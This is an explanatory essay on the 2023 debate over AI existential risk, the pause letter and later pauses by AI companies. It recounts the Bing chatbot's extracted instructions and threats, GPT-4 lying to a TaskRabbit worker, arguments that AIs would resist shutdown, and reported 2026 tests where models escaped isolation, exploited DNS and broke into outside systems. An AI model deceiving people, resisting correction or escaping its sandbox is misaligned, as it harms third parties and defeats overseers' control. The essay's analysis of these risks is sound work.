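# The 2023 Debate over Whether Human-Level AI Endangers Society

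## What was being argued about, and why in 2023

The 2023 debate over the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) was about whether AI as capable as people would endanger society, and whether companies were racing to build it faster than anyone could understand it. Philosophers and a few computer scientists had argued over such questions for decades, mostly among themselves. The debate became public after the San Francisco company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Within a year, the debate had drawn in newspapers, chief executives and heads of government.

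Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. Writers define it differently. A New York Times report, reprinted in the Khaleej Times, described AGI as a machine that can do anything the human brain can do. The philosophers Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, require only good performance across a wide range of tasks, so a system could qualify while still failing at things most adults find easy. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks.

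An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's future, such as a collapse of civilisation or a dystopia from which nobody could ever recover. In the 2023 debate, people mostly used the term to mean extinction, and many used "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably. Swoboda and colleagues find that both the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who warns of the danger, and the AI executive Aidan Gomez, who thinks it gets too much attention, use the terms this loosely.

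### From ChatGPT to GPT-4

ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a neural network that its developers train to predict text. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from a vast set of numbers adjusted during training, not from rules that a programmer wrote. According to OpenAI's announcement of a later model, GPT-4, the company first trained it to predict the next word in a huge body of documents, which included right and wrong solutions to mathematics problems and strong and weak reasoning. A model at that stage may continue a question in ways that no user wants, so OpenAI trained it further on human judgements of its answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Nobody at OpenAI wrote the model's abilities into it. Its ability to pass exams came mainly from the prediction stage, and the feedback steered how it responded.

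OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022, according to the HISTORY.com editors' *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (2025). The bank UBS estimated from outside measurements of web traffic that it had 100 million monthly users by January. Reuters' *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023) reported this as the fastest growth of any consumer application in history. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) put more trust in a lower figure of 30 million, which two people with knowledge of the numbers had given a reporter. Even 30 million was a remarkably large number of users for a product two months old.

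In early February 2023 Microsoft, OpenAI's partner and investor, gave a group of testers a version of its search engine, Bing, with a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's technology. Some long conversations with it turned hostile. TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That's No Laughing Matter* described how Marvin von Hagen, a German student, got the chatbot to disclose what looked like its confidential instructions. When he later asked what it knew about him, it called him "a potential threat to my integrity and confidentiality". The philosopher Seth Lazar recorded it writing "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you" before the messages vanished. The chatbot also compared an Associated Press reporter to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin, as NPR reported in WHYY's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some 'crazy and unhinged things'* (2023). The New York Times put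 its columnist Kevin Roose's exchange with the chatbot on the front page. According to Fortune (2023), it told Roose that its name was Sydney, that it loved him and that it wanted to escape the confines of a search engine.

People immediately disagreed about what this meant. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, told NPR that these were a handful of cases among about a million tester previews, and the company capped the number of consecutive questions on a topic. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, said Microsoft had not released the product responsibly. Connor Leahy, who runs the London AI safety company Conjecture, told TIME that Sydney was "a warning shot". The threats are weak evidence for Leahy's view. Internet text contains many threats, and a model trained on it can produce similar ones without any plan behind them. Von Hagen did not feel in danger, because the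 tool could do so little. But the episode showed millions of newspaper readers that a large company could release a system whose behaviour it had neither intended nor foreseen.

GPT-4 followed in March. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reported a score of 298 out of 400 on a simulated bar exam, the test American lawyers must pass, which put the model around the 90th percentile. The previous model, GPT-3.5, had scored 213, around the 10th. GPT-4's other results varied widely. It reached roughly the 99th percentile on the verbal part of the Graduate Record Examination, a postgraduate admissions test, but stayed below the 5th in competitive programming and between the 8th and 22nd in a school exam on English literature. OpenAI called the model less capable than humans in many real-world scenarios.

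The bar exam result, probably the most repeated of these, was later revised down. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) summarises a reanalysis by a researcher named Martinez, who compared GPT-4 with more representative groups of candidates. He put it at the 68th percentile of July candidates and the 45th percentile of qualified attorneys, but only the 15th percentile of qualified attorneys on the written sections. But the gap between the two models' raw scores is the same whatever the comparison group, and it was the speed of improvement that alarmed people.

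OpenAI also reported that its engineers had accurately forecast GPT-4's final error rate at predicting text, using models trained with as little as a ten-thousandth of the computing power. They could forecast some practical skills as well, but wrote that others "remain hard to predict". The company withheld the model's size, hardware and training data, citing competition and safety.

Later in March, a team at Microsoft published a 155-page paper, "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", which argued that GPT-4 was a step towards AGI. According to the Khaleej Times, the researchers had asked an early version how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. The model's answer was to set the eggs on the book in three rows and lay the laptop flat on top of them, as a platform for the rest. It also wrote a rhyming proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers. When the team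 deleted the horn from a program that drew a unicorn, the model put it back. Sébastien Bubeck, the lead author, said GPT-4 could do many, if not most, of the things he had expected it to fail at.

Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University called the paper a public relations pitch in the format of research, and pointed out that the researchers acknowledge in the introduction that their approach is subjective and informal. Outsiders could not repeat the tests, because Microsoft had used a version of GPT-4 that the public never received. The psychologist Alison Gopnik doubted that GPT-4's text came from anything like human reasoning or common sense. The examples are decent evidence of the breadth of the model's abilities but weak evidence of its reliability, since the researchers chose which ones to show and Ece Kamar, a Microsoft researcher, conceded that the model's behaviour was not always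 consistent.

By then, OpenAI itself had written that it was concerned a race between developers would lower safety standards. By the end of the month, an open letter had called for a six-month pause in training more powerful systems.

### The argument for risk

The main argument concerns AI systems that pursue goals. Having a goal in this sense does not require feelings. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009) calls any system intelligent if it tries to accomplish something by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it, whatever its internal design.

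The argument begins with the difficulty of saying what we want. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and then found that he could not eat. Swoboda and colleagues note that the computer scientist Stuart Russell uses the story to show the gap between what a person wishes for and what that person really wants. The mathematician Norbert Wiener gave an earlier, industrial example in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped it six months earlier. Researchers call an AI system misaligned when it pursues a goal that its makers did not intend.

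The orthogonality thesis is a response to the hope that a really intelligent machine would understand what its makers meant. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) states it as the claim that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal can be. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A system could be very skilled in this sense and use that skill only to calculate the decimals of pi. The thesis could hold even if there are moral truths, because a system might plan superbly and still lack the ability to grasp them, or might grasp them and have a stronger desire for something else.

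The orthogonality thesis is a claim about what is possible, so it doesn't establish how likely a given way of building AI is to produce bad goals. Bostrom, writing a decade before ChatGPT, thought that a machine with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, would be easier to build than one with human-like values. But a model that has learned from human writing contains a good deal of information about what people value. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell went further in a 2024 interview that Swoboda and colleagues quote, saying she did not believe that a superintelligent system would fail to care about our values. She and Bostrom disagree about whether knowing what people value would lead a machine to act on it, and neither the definition of intelligence nor the thesis settles that.

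Instrumental convergence is the claim that most final goals give a reason to seek the same means. Omohundro's example is a robot built only to play chess. It can't play if someone unplugs it, so a sufficiently capable robot has a reason to prevent that. It also has a reason to take more computers, because they would help it play better. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he complained that very clever people kept disputing this when his nine-year-old nephew could explain it to friends.

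Bostrom lists the means that he expects a wide range of agents to seek:

- their own survival, provided that the goal lies at least partly in the future
- the preservation of their present goals, because an agent that wants something else tomorrow will do less for what it wants today
- better reasoning and better technology
- resources such as energy, matter and computing power

A system with a modest goal may still seek more and more resources. An agent that has to make exactly 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources to recheck its count, as long as it had no better use for them. Bostrom qualifies this claim by noting that expansion may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks technology that makes it easy, or that has equally powerful rivals. A reason to seek something is also only a tendency, so it isn't enough to predict what a particular system will do.

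OpenAI repeated this reasoning in its report on GPT-4 and let an outside group, the Alignment Research Center, test the model for the abilities needed to seek power. The testers connected GPT-4 to a program that let it run code and delegate work to copies of itself, then tested whether it could earn money, set up further copies and make itself harder to shut down. It was ineffective at all of these tasks. In one trial, the model needed a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, and contacted a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit. When the worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot, the model replied that it had a vision impairment. The lie shows that GPT-4 could deceive someone in the course of a task, but not that it sought power of its own accord, because the testers had set the task. The finding that GPT-4 was ineffective is also limited, because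 the group never had the final version and could not train the model further for these tasks.

The last part of the argument is that a system pursuing the wrong goal would be hard to correct. By instrumental convergence, it would have a reason to resist being switched off or having its goals changed. A superintelligent system would probably succeed, since it would plan and persuade far better than the people trying to stop it. In Swoboda and colleagues' reconstruction, the argument concludes that control would be virtually impossible to regain. Wiener described a version in which the machine need not resist, because if it works faster than people can follow, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

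Much depends on how large the gap in ability is and how quickly it opens. The usual reason for expecting a sudden gap is the intelligence explosion, which the statistician I. J. Good described in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). A machine that surpassed every human at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good's premises imply the first improvement, but not how fast later ones would come or whether each would be harder to find than the one before. Slow improvement would leave people time to notice faults and repair them.

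A second route to disaster is human misuse of AI, which requires neither wayward goals nor superintelligence. The main fear is biological and chemical weapons. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which researchers had an AI system for designing medicines generate thousands of potential chemical warfare agents, some possibly deadlier than any known. Language models could also give untrained people step-by-step advice. OpenAI reported a milder demonstration in which a tester gave GPT-4 tools for searching chemical literature and catalogues, and used it to find purchasable alternatives to a leukaemia drug. When the tester tried to buy one, the supplier required a university or laboratory address, but the compound still arrived at the tester's home. Making and spreading a weapon is much harder than ordering a compound, and most imaginable attacks would fall far short of causing extinction.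 But doubts about whether machines would ever seek power don't weaken this concern, because it involves people who already intend harm.

### Where the ideas came from, and who took which side

None of this was new in 2023. Wiener was answering people who held that a machine can produce only what its makers put into it. He pointed to checkers programs that could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of training and play. Good added the idea of an intelligence explosion five years later. Omohundro presented his chess robot example at a conference in Memphis in 2008. Bostrom credited him as a pioneer but dropped his word "drives", which suggests a psychological urge. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the theory to a wide readership, and Russell published a book on the problem of control in 2019. All of them reasoned about machines that did not yet exist, and after ChatGPT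 and GPT-4 many people thought such machines might be close.

The people who argued in public at the time broadly held one of three positions. The first group was alarmed by existential risk. They accepted a version of the argument above, feared misuse, or both, and wanted much stronger safeguards or a halt. They disagreed greatly about how likely a catastrophe was.

Others were concerned with the harm AI was already doing. According to Swoboda and colleagues, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru regarded talk of extinction as a diversion by people who were themselves investing heavily in AI. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch wanted attention on misinformation, biased systems and the loss of privacy. TIME also noted that the training meant to make chatbots polite relied on poorly paid workers in the global south, who had to read harmful material so that the models would learn to avoid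 it.

A third group thought AI was broadly safe and beneficial. Some believed human-level AI was far off. Others saw no reason a machine would seek power unless someone built it to, and worried more about losing AI's benefits to hasty regulation.

Individuals did not always fit these divisions. Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, one of the companies building the technology, was sceptical of speculative predictions and said that AI's current problems deserved full attention. His stated view matched that of some of the industry's harshest critics.

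## The pause letter and the argument that companies were racing ahead of understanding

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has worked since 2014 to steer new technologies away from large-scale risks, called for a six-month pause. Its letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), is dated 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The Institute's staff wrote it after consulting Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI organisations. The other signatories first saw the letter when the Institute asked them to sign it.

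The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key companies, and they wanted governments to impose it if the companies could not arrange it quickly. Other AI research and the sale of existing products could continue. During the pause, the laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety rules, with independent auditors to oversee them, so that any system that followed the rules would be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, legal liability for harm caused by AI, and watermarks to help people tell synthetic material from real.

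By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures. Besides Bengio and Russell, the signatories included the physicist John Hopfield, who had invented an early kind of neural network, the economist Daron Acemoglu, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. They did not all fear the same thing. Gary Marcus, for example, signed although he was one of the best-known critics of the idea that language models were close to human intelligence. Some signatories worked in the industry, including three researchers at Google's laboratory DeepMind and Emad Mostaque, who ran the image-generation company Stability AI. Elon Musk also signed, and in July, before the six months were up, he launched his own AI company. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky explained in TIME that he refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little.

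The case for a pause combined the claims that companies were in "an out-of-control race" and that they were building systems that "no one – not even their creators – can understand, predict, or reliably control". Competition is more dangerous when companies don't understand their products, and it also leaves them less time to learn how those products work.

### Why no company would stop alone

Suppose two companies, A and B, each have to choose between pausing and continuing. The payoffs below are invented and cover everything a company cares about, including profit, reputation and the chance that a rushed system does serious harm. A's payoff comes first in each pair.

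| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A continues** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 4 by continuing and 3 by pausing. If B continues, A gets 1 by continuing and 0 by pausing. So A does better by continuing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both continue and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each by pausing. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Good intentions do not solve it, because a company that pauses alone gets the worst result in the table.

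A regulator could change the outcome by detecting forbidden training and imposing a penalty worth 2. Continuing would then bring A only 2 when B pauses and −1 when B continues, so pausing would be the better choice in both cases. This is why it mattered that the pause be verifiable and that governments be ready to enforce it.

The Future of Life Institute also made an argument that implies a different game. Its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023) says that nobody "wins" by launching a system that may be uncontrollable, and that the companies would probably like a pause but felt competitive pressure. If continuing alone brings 2 instead of 4, because the company that gets ahead would also suffer from a disaster, each company would prefer to pause as long as it was sure that the other would too. In that game, the companies need a way to check on each other,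 but no penalty. Which game describes the real companies depends largely on how likely their executives think a disaster is.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety companies would give up in a race and what happens as more companies join, which a table with two choices can't show. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random from between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's system causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works.

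A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When *μ* is large, differences in skill mostly decide the race, so a team gains little by skimping on safety.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team reduces its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by about *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it, because it gains *e* whenever the winning system works, which happens with probability *s*. The expected gain is therefore *εse*/*μ*. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by *ε*, so the expected cost is *ε*/*n*. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

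*s* = *μ*/(*en*), or *s* = 1 if *μ* is at least *en*.

With *μ* = 1 and complete enmity, two teams choose a safety level of one half, and the risk of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the risk is 80%. Halving the enmity lowers the risk to 60% for five teams and to zero for two.

Armstrong and his co-authors found, unexpectedly, that teams become less safe when they know more about their own or their rivals' capabilities. For two completely hostile teams with *μ* = 2, the formula gives full safety and no risk if neither team knows any capabilities. If each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 33%, because a team that knows it is weak takes chances to make up for it. If both teams know both capabilities, the risk is 42%, because a leader with a rival close behind cuts safety to stay in front. More teams generally mean more danger, but when each team knows only its own capability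 and skill matters a lot, extra teams can reduce the risk, because a weak and reckless team is less likely to win.

These percentages are not forecasts, because the model's teams choose their safety level once, cannot bargain, and trade safety for speed at an assumed fixed rate. The model does give a reason to expect that merging projects or building trust would help, which supports the letter's call for joint rules. The result about information is less convenient for the signatories, because a public register of who owns the most computing power would help regulators but also show each company how close its rivals were.

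### What nobody understood

The engineers who built GPT-4 could look at every number in it and knew exactly what arithmetic the program performed on those numbers. But they could not say which numbers made the model give a certain answer, or what it would do with a question unlike any they had tried. A single artificial neuron, one of the network's small calculating units, often responds to several unrelated things, and the network spreads a single idea over many neurons.

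An OpenAI experiment from May 2023 illustrates how little people knew. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Steven Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 write an explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019, then tested how well each explanation predicted when its neuron would be active. Only a little over 1,000 explanations scored well, about one for every 300 neurons.

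The letter's word "predict" touched on a separate dispute about whether a model's abilities can be forecast. OpenAI could forecast GPT-4's overall error rate from smaller models, but not all its skills. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from the small models. One example was arithmetic with two- or three-digit numbers. Small versions of GPT-3 got almost every problem wrong, but accuracy rose sharply at 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). If dangerous skills appear in the same way, a company might not know that it had built a dangerous system until after training it.

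Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in April 2023, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, that the jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. Suppose an answer has five digits and counts as correct only if all five are right. A model that gets each digit right half the time gets the whole answer right about 3% of the time. At 80% per digit, that rises to 33%, and at 95% it reaches 77%. The underlying skill improves steadily, but the score stays near zero and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, GPT-3's sudden improvement in arithmetic became gradual. They also found that more than 92% of the reported emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under two strict scoring methods.

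This removed much of the mystery but only part of the safety problem. A steady trend is useful to a forecaster who already knows which skill to measure and how good a model must be at it to matter in practice. Someone attacking a computer network may have no use for a model's code until it is correct, so a real dancan still arrive abruptly. The problem remains in 2026. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in November that he expected models to gain "further transformative capabilities" once their skill at predicting text reached a range he specified, but he could not say what those capabilities would be.

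Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, has advanced a good deal since the letter. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced how its model Claude added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the answer while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked Claude how it had done the sum, it described the school method of carrying the one. Their tracing method gave them a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

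Companies now use some of this knowledge to supervise their models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), detectors inspect the internal activity of the company's most capable models at every step of their output and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. Those systems also read the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. As with Claude's addition, however, written reasoning doesn't always match what the model is doing. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) noted that research had shown this, and that Pachocki said OpenAI had designed its training to make such concealment less likely. By November Pachocki expected the main methods of checking models to get worse as the models improved, partly because models would more often recognise that they were being tested. The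 second claim has held up, because although researchers understand far more than they did in 2023, they still cannot inspect a leading model and establish what it will do.

### The objections, and how the Institute answered

In *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, published in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, Arvind Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor objected that the letter exaggerated what GPT-4 could do. The letter cited OpenAI's report for the claim that AI was "becoming human-competitive at general tasks", but exams written for people reveal little about how useful a model is at work. Kapoor and Narayanan called the letter "criti-hype", meaning criticism that advertises its target, because it portrayed the companies as makers of almost magical tools.

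The Institute replied that human-level AI might be possible sooner than many expected. It conceded that it might be wrong but argued that the consequences of being right were too serious to ignore. It added that people who considered human-level AI hype still had reason to worry, since malicious users could already do harm with existing systems. The objection was largely fair as a description of GPT-4, and the later downward revision of the bar exam result supports it. But it was a poor guide to the next three years, and AI has since produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

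Kapoor and Narayanan also thought the signatories had picked the right subjects but the wrong dangers. The letter warned of machines flooding the world with propaganda. The two replied that getting people to see falsehoods had always been harder than writing them. They worried more about careless use. The news site CNET had published 77 financial articles drafted by an automated tool and later found errors in 41 of them.

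Critics of the pause letter expected AI to shift power from workers to a few companies long before it abolished all jobs. Image generators already used artists' work without paying them. The critics also pointed to security holes. Users had extracted confidential details from almost every chatbot on the market, and an attacker who hijacked an AI assistant might steal personal data or shut down other systems. None of these problems required a more powerful model, so a pause in training would not fix them.

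The Institute answered that it also cared about present harms and had supported laws against them, including the European Union's AI Act. This addressed the charge of indifference but did not show how a pause would help people whom existing products were harming. The letter's other proposals, such as liability, could have helped them more. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors, whose 2021 paper on language models the letter cited, rejected the letter for similar reasons.

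Nobody had shown that any safety problem could be solved in the six months the letter proposed, or defined "more powerful than GPT-4". The Future of Life Institute suggested measuring power by the amount of computation used in training. It admitted that the reforms it wanted would take longer than six months, but hoped that a short pause would get the companies talking and give politicians a reason to act. The length of the pause was therefore a political choice, and the letter would have been more convincing if the signatories had said what should happen if the work was unfinished when the pause ended.

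Other critics doubted that anyone could enforce a pause. Bill Gates said that asking one group to stop would not solve the challenges. Kapoor and Narayanan argued that the comparison with nuclear weapons and human cloning failed because language models were much cheaper to build and the expertise was already widespread. A compressed model about as capable as GPT-3, two versions before GPT-4, could run on a 2020 laptop. The Institute replied that the pause concerned only the few organisations able to train something beyond GPT-4. It cited a precedent from the 1970s, when biologists halted some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on safety rules in 1975.

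The laptop model showed how quickly a limit like the one the Institute proposed goes out of date, because what only three companies can build this year may run on ordinary equipment a few years later. It did not prove that the limit was unenforceable, since the model fell well below it. The Asilomar precedent is also weaker than the Institute suggested, because the biologists who stopped had no product on sale and no investors waiting for the next one.

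The last worry was that a pause would let rivals, particularly in China, overtake the companies that obeyed it. The Institute wrote that six months was "not long enough" for that. Evidence from 2026 makes this doubtful. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that leading American companies were rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If American companies alone had paused for six months, they would have lost at least half of that lead, and possibly all. The Institute's reply holds for a pause that includes every leading developer, which is what the letter asked for, but nobody explained how to get Chinese companies to join.

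### The letter's four questions in 2026

The signatories asked whether we should let machines fill our information channels with falsehoods, and whether we should automate all jobs, build minds that might replace us, and risk losing control of civilisation. Most readers took these questions as warnings.

AI-made propaganda is now common, but it has not overwhelmed public debate the way the question implied. In 2024 Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI-generated media in that year's elections around the world and found that half were not meant to deceive. Most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. More serious campaigns followed. In October 2026 The Record reported that OpenAI had banned accounts behind Russian and Iranian operations. The Russians had used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough to draw official denials.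 But they also ran a front research centre in Latin America, staffed by locals who apparently did not know who they were working for. The Iranians' AI-written social media comments seem to have attracted little attention. Both cases fit the argument that finding an audience for propaganda is harder than producing it.

Nothing close to the literal warning about jobs has come true. The Budget Lab at Yale University found no discernible disruption of the American labour market as a whole in the nearly three years after ChatGPT's release. Young people starting their careers may be an exception. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, 2025) used payroll records to study workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, and found that their employment had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed workers. Higher interest rates and a slump in hiring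 by technology companies could explain part of that fall, though the researchers tried to allow for such effects. In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* still listed serious economic disruption as a risk.

The letter said only that machines might "eventually" replace humanity, and none has done so. Who takes that possibility seriously has changed. In *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on 30 November 2026, company leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

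Later events have supported the letter most on the question of control. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with some of their safeguards reduced. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that the models got around the controls meant to isolate them, broke into parts of the company's own research systems and then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reported that Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed incidents in which their models gained access to real organisations during tests.

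This is far from losing control of a civilisation. OpenAI could still shut the models down, and an intrusion during a hacking test does not prove that a model seeks power, since the test was of its ability to break into systems. But the models did act outside limits that their makers had set and expected to hold, which would not happen if the makers could "reliably control" them. Kapoor and Narayanan's third point also looks half right. They correctly identified security as the urgent problem, but they expected people to attack existing models, and in this case more capable models carried out the attack themselves.

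### No pause, and then several short ones

None of the leading companies adopted the pause. Altman said in April 2023 that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he was correcting a claim in an early version of the letter, not agreeing to pause. In May Google announced that it was training its next model, Gemini. When the six months ended in September, the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023) pointed to political results instead: a stronger draft of the EU's AI law, hearings in the US Congress and emergency meetings at the White House. The letter was one of several causes, since ChatGPT and GPT-4 would have alarmed politicians anyway.

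In October 2025 the Institute's Statement on Superintelligence called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely and controllably, as well as strong public support. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, the signatories included five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and public figures from both left and right. The statement avoided two weaknesses of the old letter by setting no arbitrary time limit and not restricting ordinary AI products. But nobody can say exactly where superintelligence begins, so a company could approach the threshold for years while denying that it had reached it.

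In September 2023 Anthropic committed to pausing development of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. The Center for AI Safety cited that decision in November, when it organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Anthropic's withdrawal of the commitments is what one would expect from the first payoff table, because a company that promises to stop whatever its rivals do is agreeing to accept the worst result in the table.

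Later that year, OpenAI stopped twice without any agreement with its rivals. On 18 August it disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. This stage of training rewards a model for successful behaviour. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold. Its two reasons were the break-in at Hugging Face and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the level of hacking ability that the company classed as critical. OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Anthropic responded that it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

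Despite the improvements, experimental models exploited a flaw in DNS, the system that turns website names into numerical addresses, to reach outside services that OpenAI had tried to block. OpenAI stopped training again in September. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing other incidents, in which its agents went beyond their instructions while searching American government websites. In one case, agents found public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. Radar Digital reported in *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) that training resumed on 1 October after 11 days.

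OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, says that the company now trains its most advanced models without a live internet connection and that a central system can now halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Two days earlier, OpenAI had announced that four outside organisations would begin assessing its models and safeguards from inside the company. This resembles the independent auditing that the letter demanded, but OpenAI admitted the assessors voluntarily and no law obliges it to keep them.

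The pauses show that the race claim was too strong if it meant that no company could ever stop alone. After a serious incident, a company has its own reason to stop, because continuing threatens the company itself. But the pauses also show how little a company will do alone. OpenAI's two pauses totaled less than a month, while the letter had asked for six months, and both came after its models had already escaped their limits.

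Anthropic's position changed too. In his September essay, Amodei wrote that the industry had to make models more capable at a slower pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, he disclosed that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve its security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reported that the company would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones.

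By then the heads of both companies were asking for something close to the collective slowdown that the letter had proposed. President Donald Trump had agreed with China's leader, Xi Jinping, to share information on AI dangers, but told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". The companies also had to agree on what to limit. Pachocki proposed common limits that no developer would cross until people could understand and monitor AI better. One of the measures would be perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts text. Models predict text in small pieces, and Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic's models divide each word into more pieces than OpenAI's do. This makes each piece easier to predict, so Anthropic's models look closer to any fixed limit than they are. Pachocki had allowed for other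 measurements alongside perplexity, but OpenAI had not yet proposed an exact threshold or said what a company would have to prove before crossing it.

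## Yudkowsky's TIME article and the argument that catastrophe is the default outcome

Eliezer Yudkowsky thought a six-month pause was better than nothing but nowhere near enough. A co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, he had spent twenty years trying to get the industry to take the danger of superintelligence seriously. In TIME on 29 March 2023, he wrote that the most likely result of building a superhumanly smart AI in anything like present conditions "is that literally everyone on Earth will die". Unlike most people who warned of extinction that year, who described it as a risk, Yudkowsky expected it to happen.

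His argument rests on four premises:

- Current methods will produce a superhuman AI that does not do what we want and does not care about people.
- Humanity would lose a conflict with such an AI.
- Nobody could learn from a failure, because the first one would kill everyone.
- Learning how to build such an AI safely may take decades, and companies could build one much sooner.

He concluded that all large training runs must stop, everywhere and indefinitely.

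Yudkowsky accepted that an AI could in principle care about people, but said that nobody knew how to make one that did. He argued that an AI without such care would be dangerous even if it did not hate people, because it would have other uses for the atoms in their bodies. He added that the argument does not depend on whether the AI is conscious.

Yudkowsky compared a conflict with superhuman AI to a ten-year-old playing chess against Stockfish 15, one of the strongest chess programs, and to the 11th century fighting the 21st. He asked readers to imagine a civilisation thinking at millions of times human speed. *The Problem*, which makes a similar case, points out that transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. But a language model performs billions of operations to produce a single word, so faster switching does not make its thoughts ten million times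 faster. The AI would not have to stay inside computers either. Some laboratories will make proteins from DNA sequences that customers email to them, and Yudkowsky thought an AI could use such a service to build artificial life.

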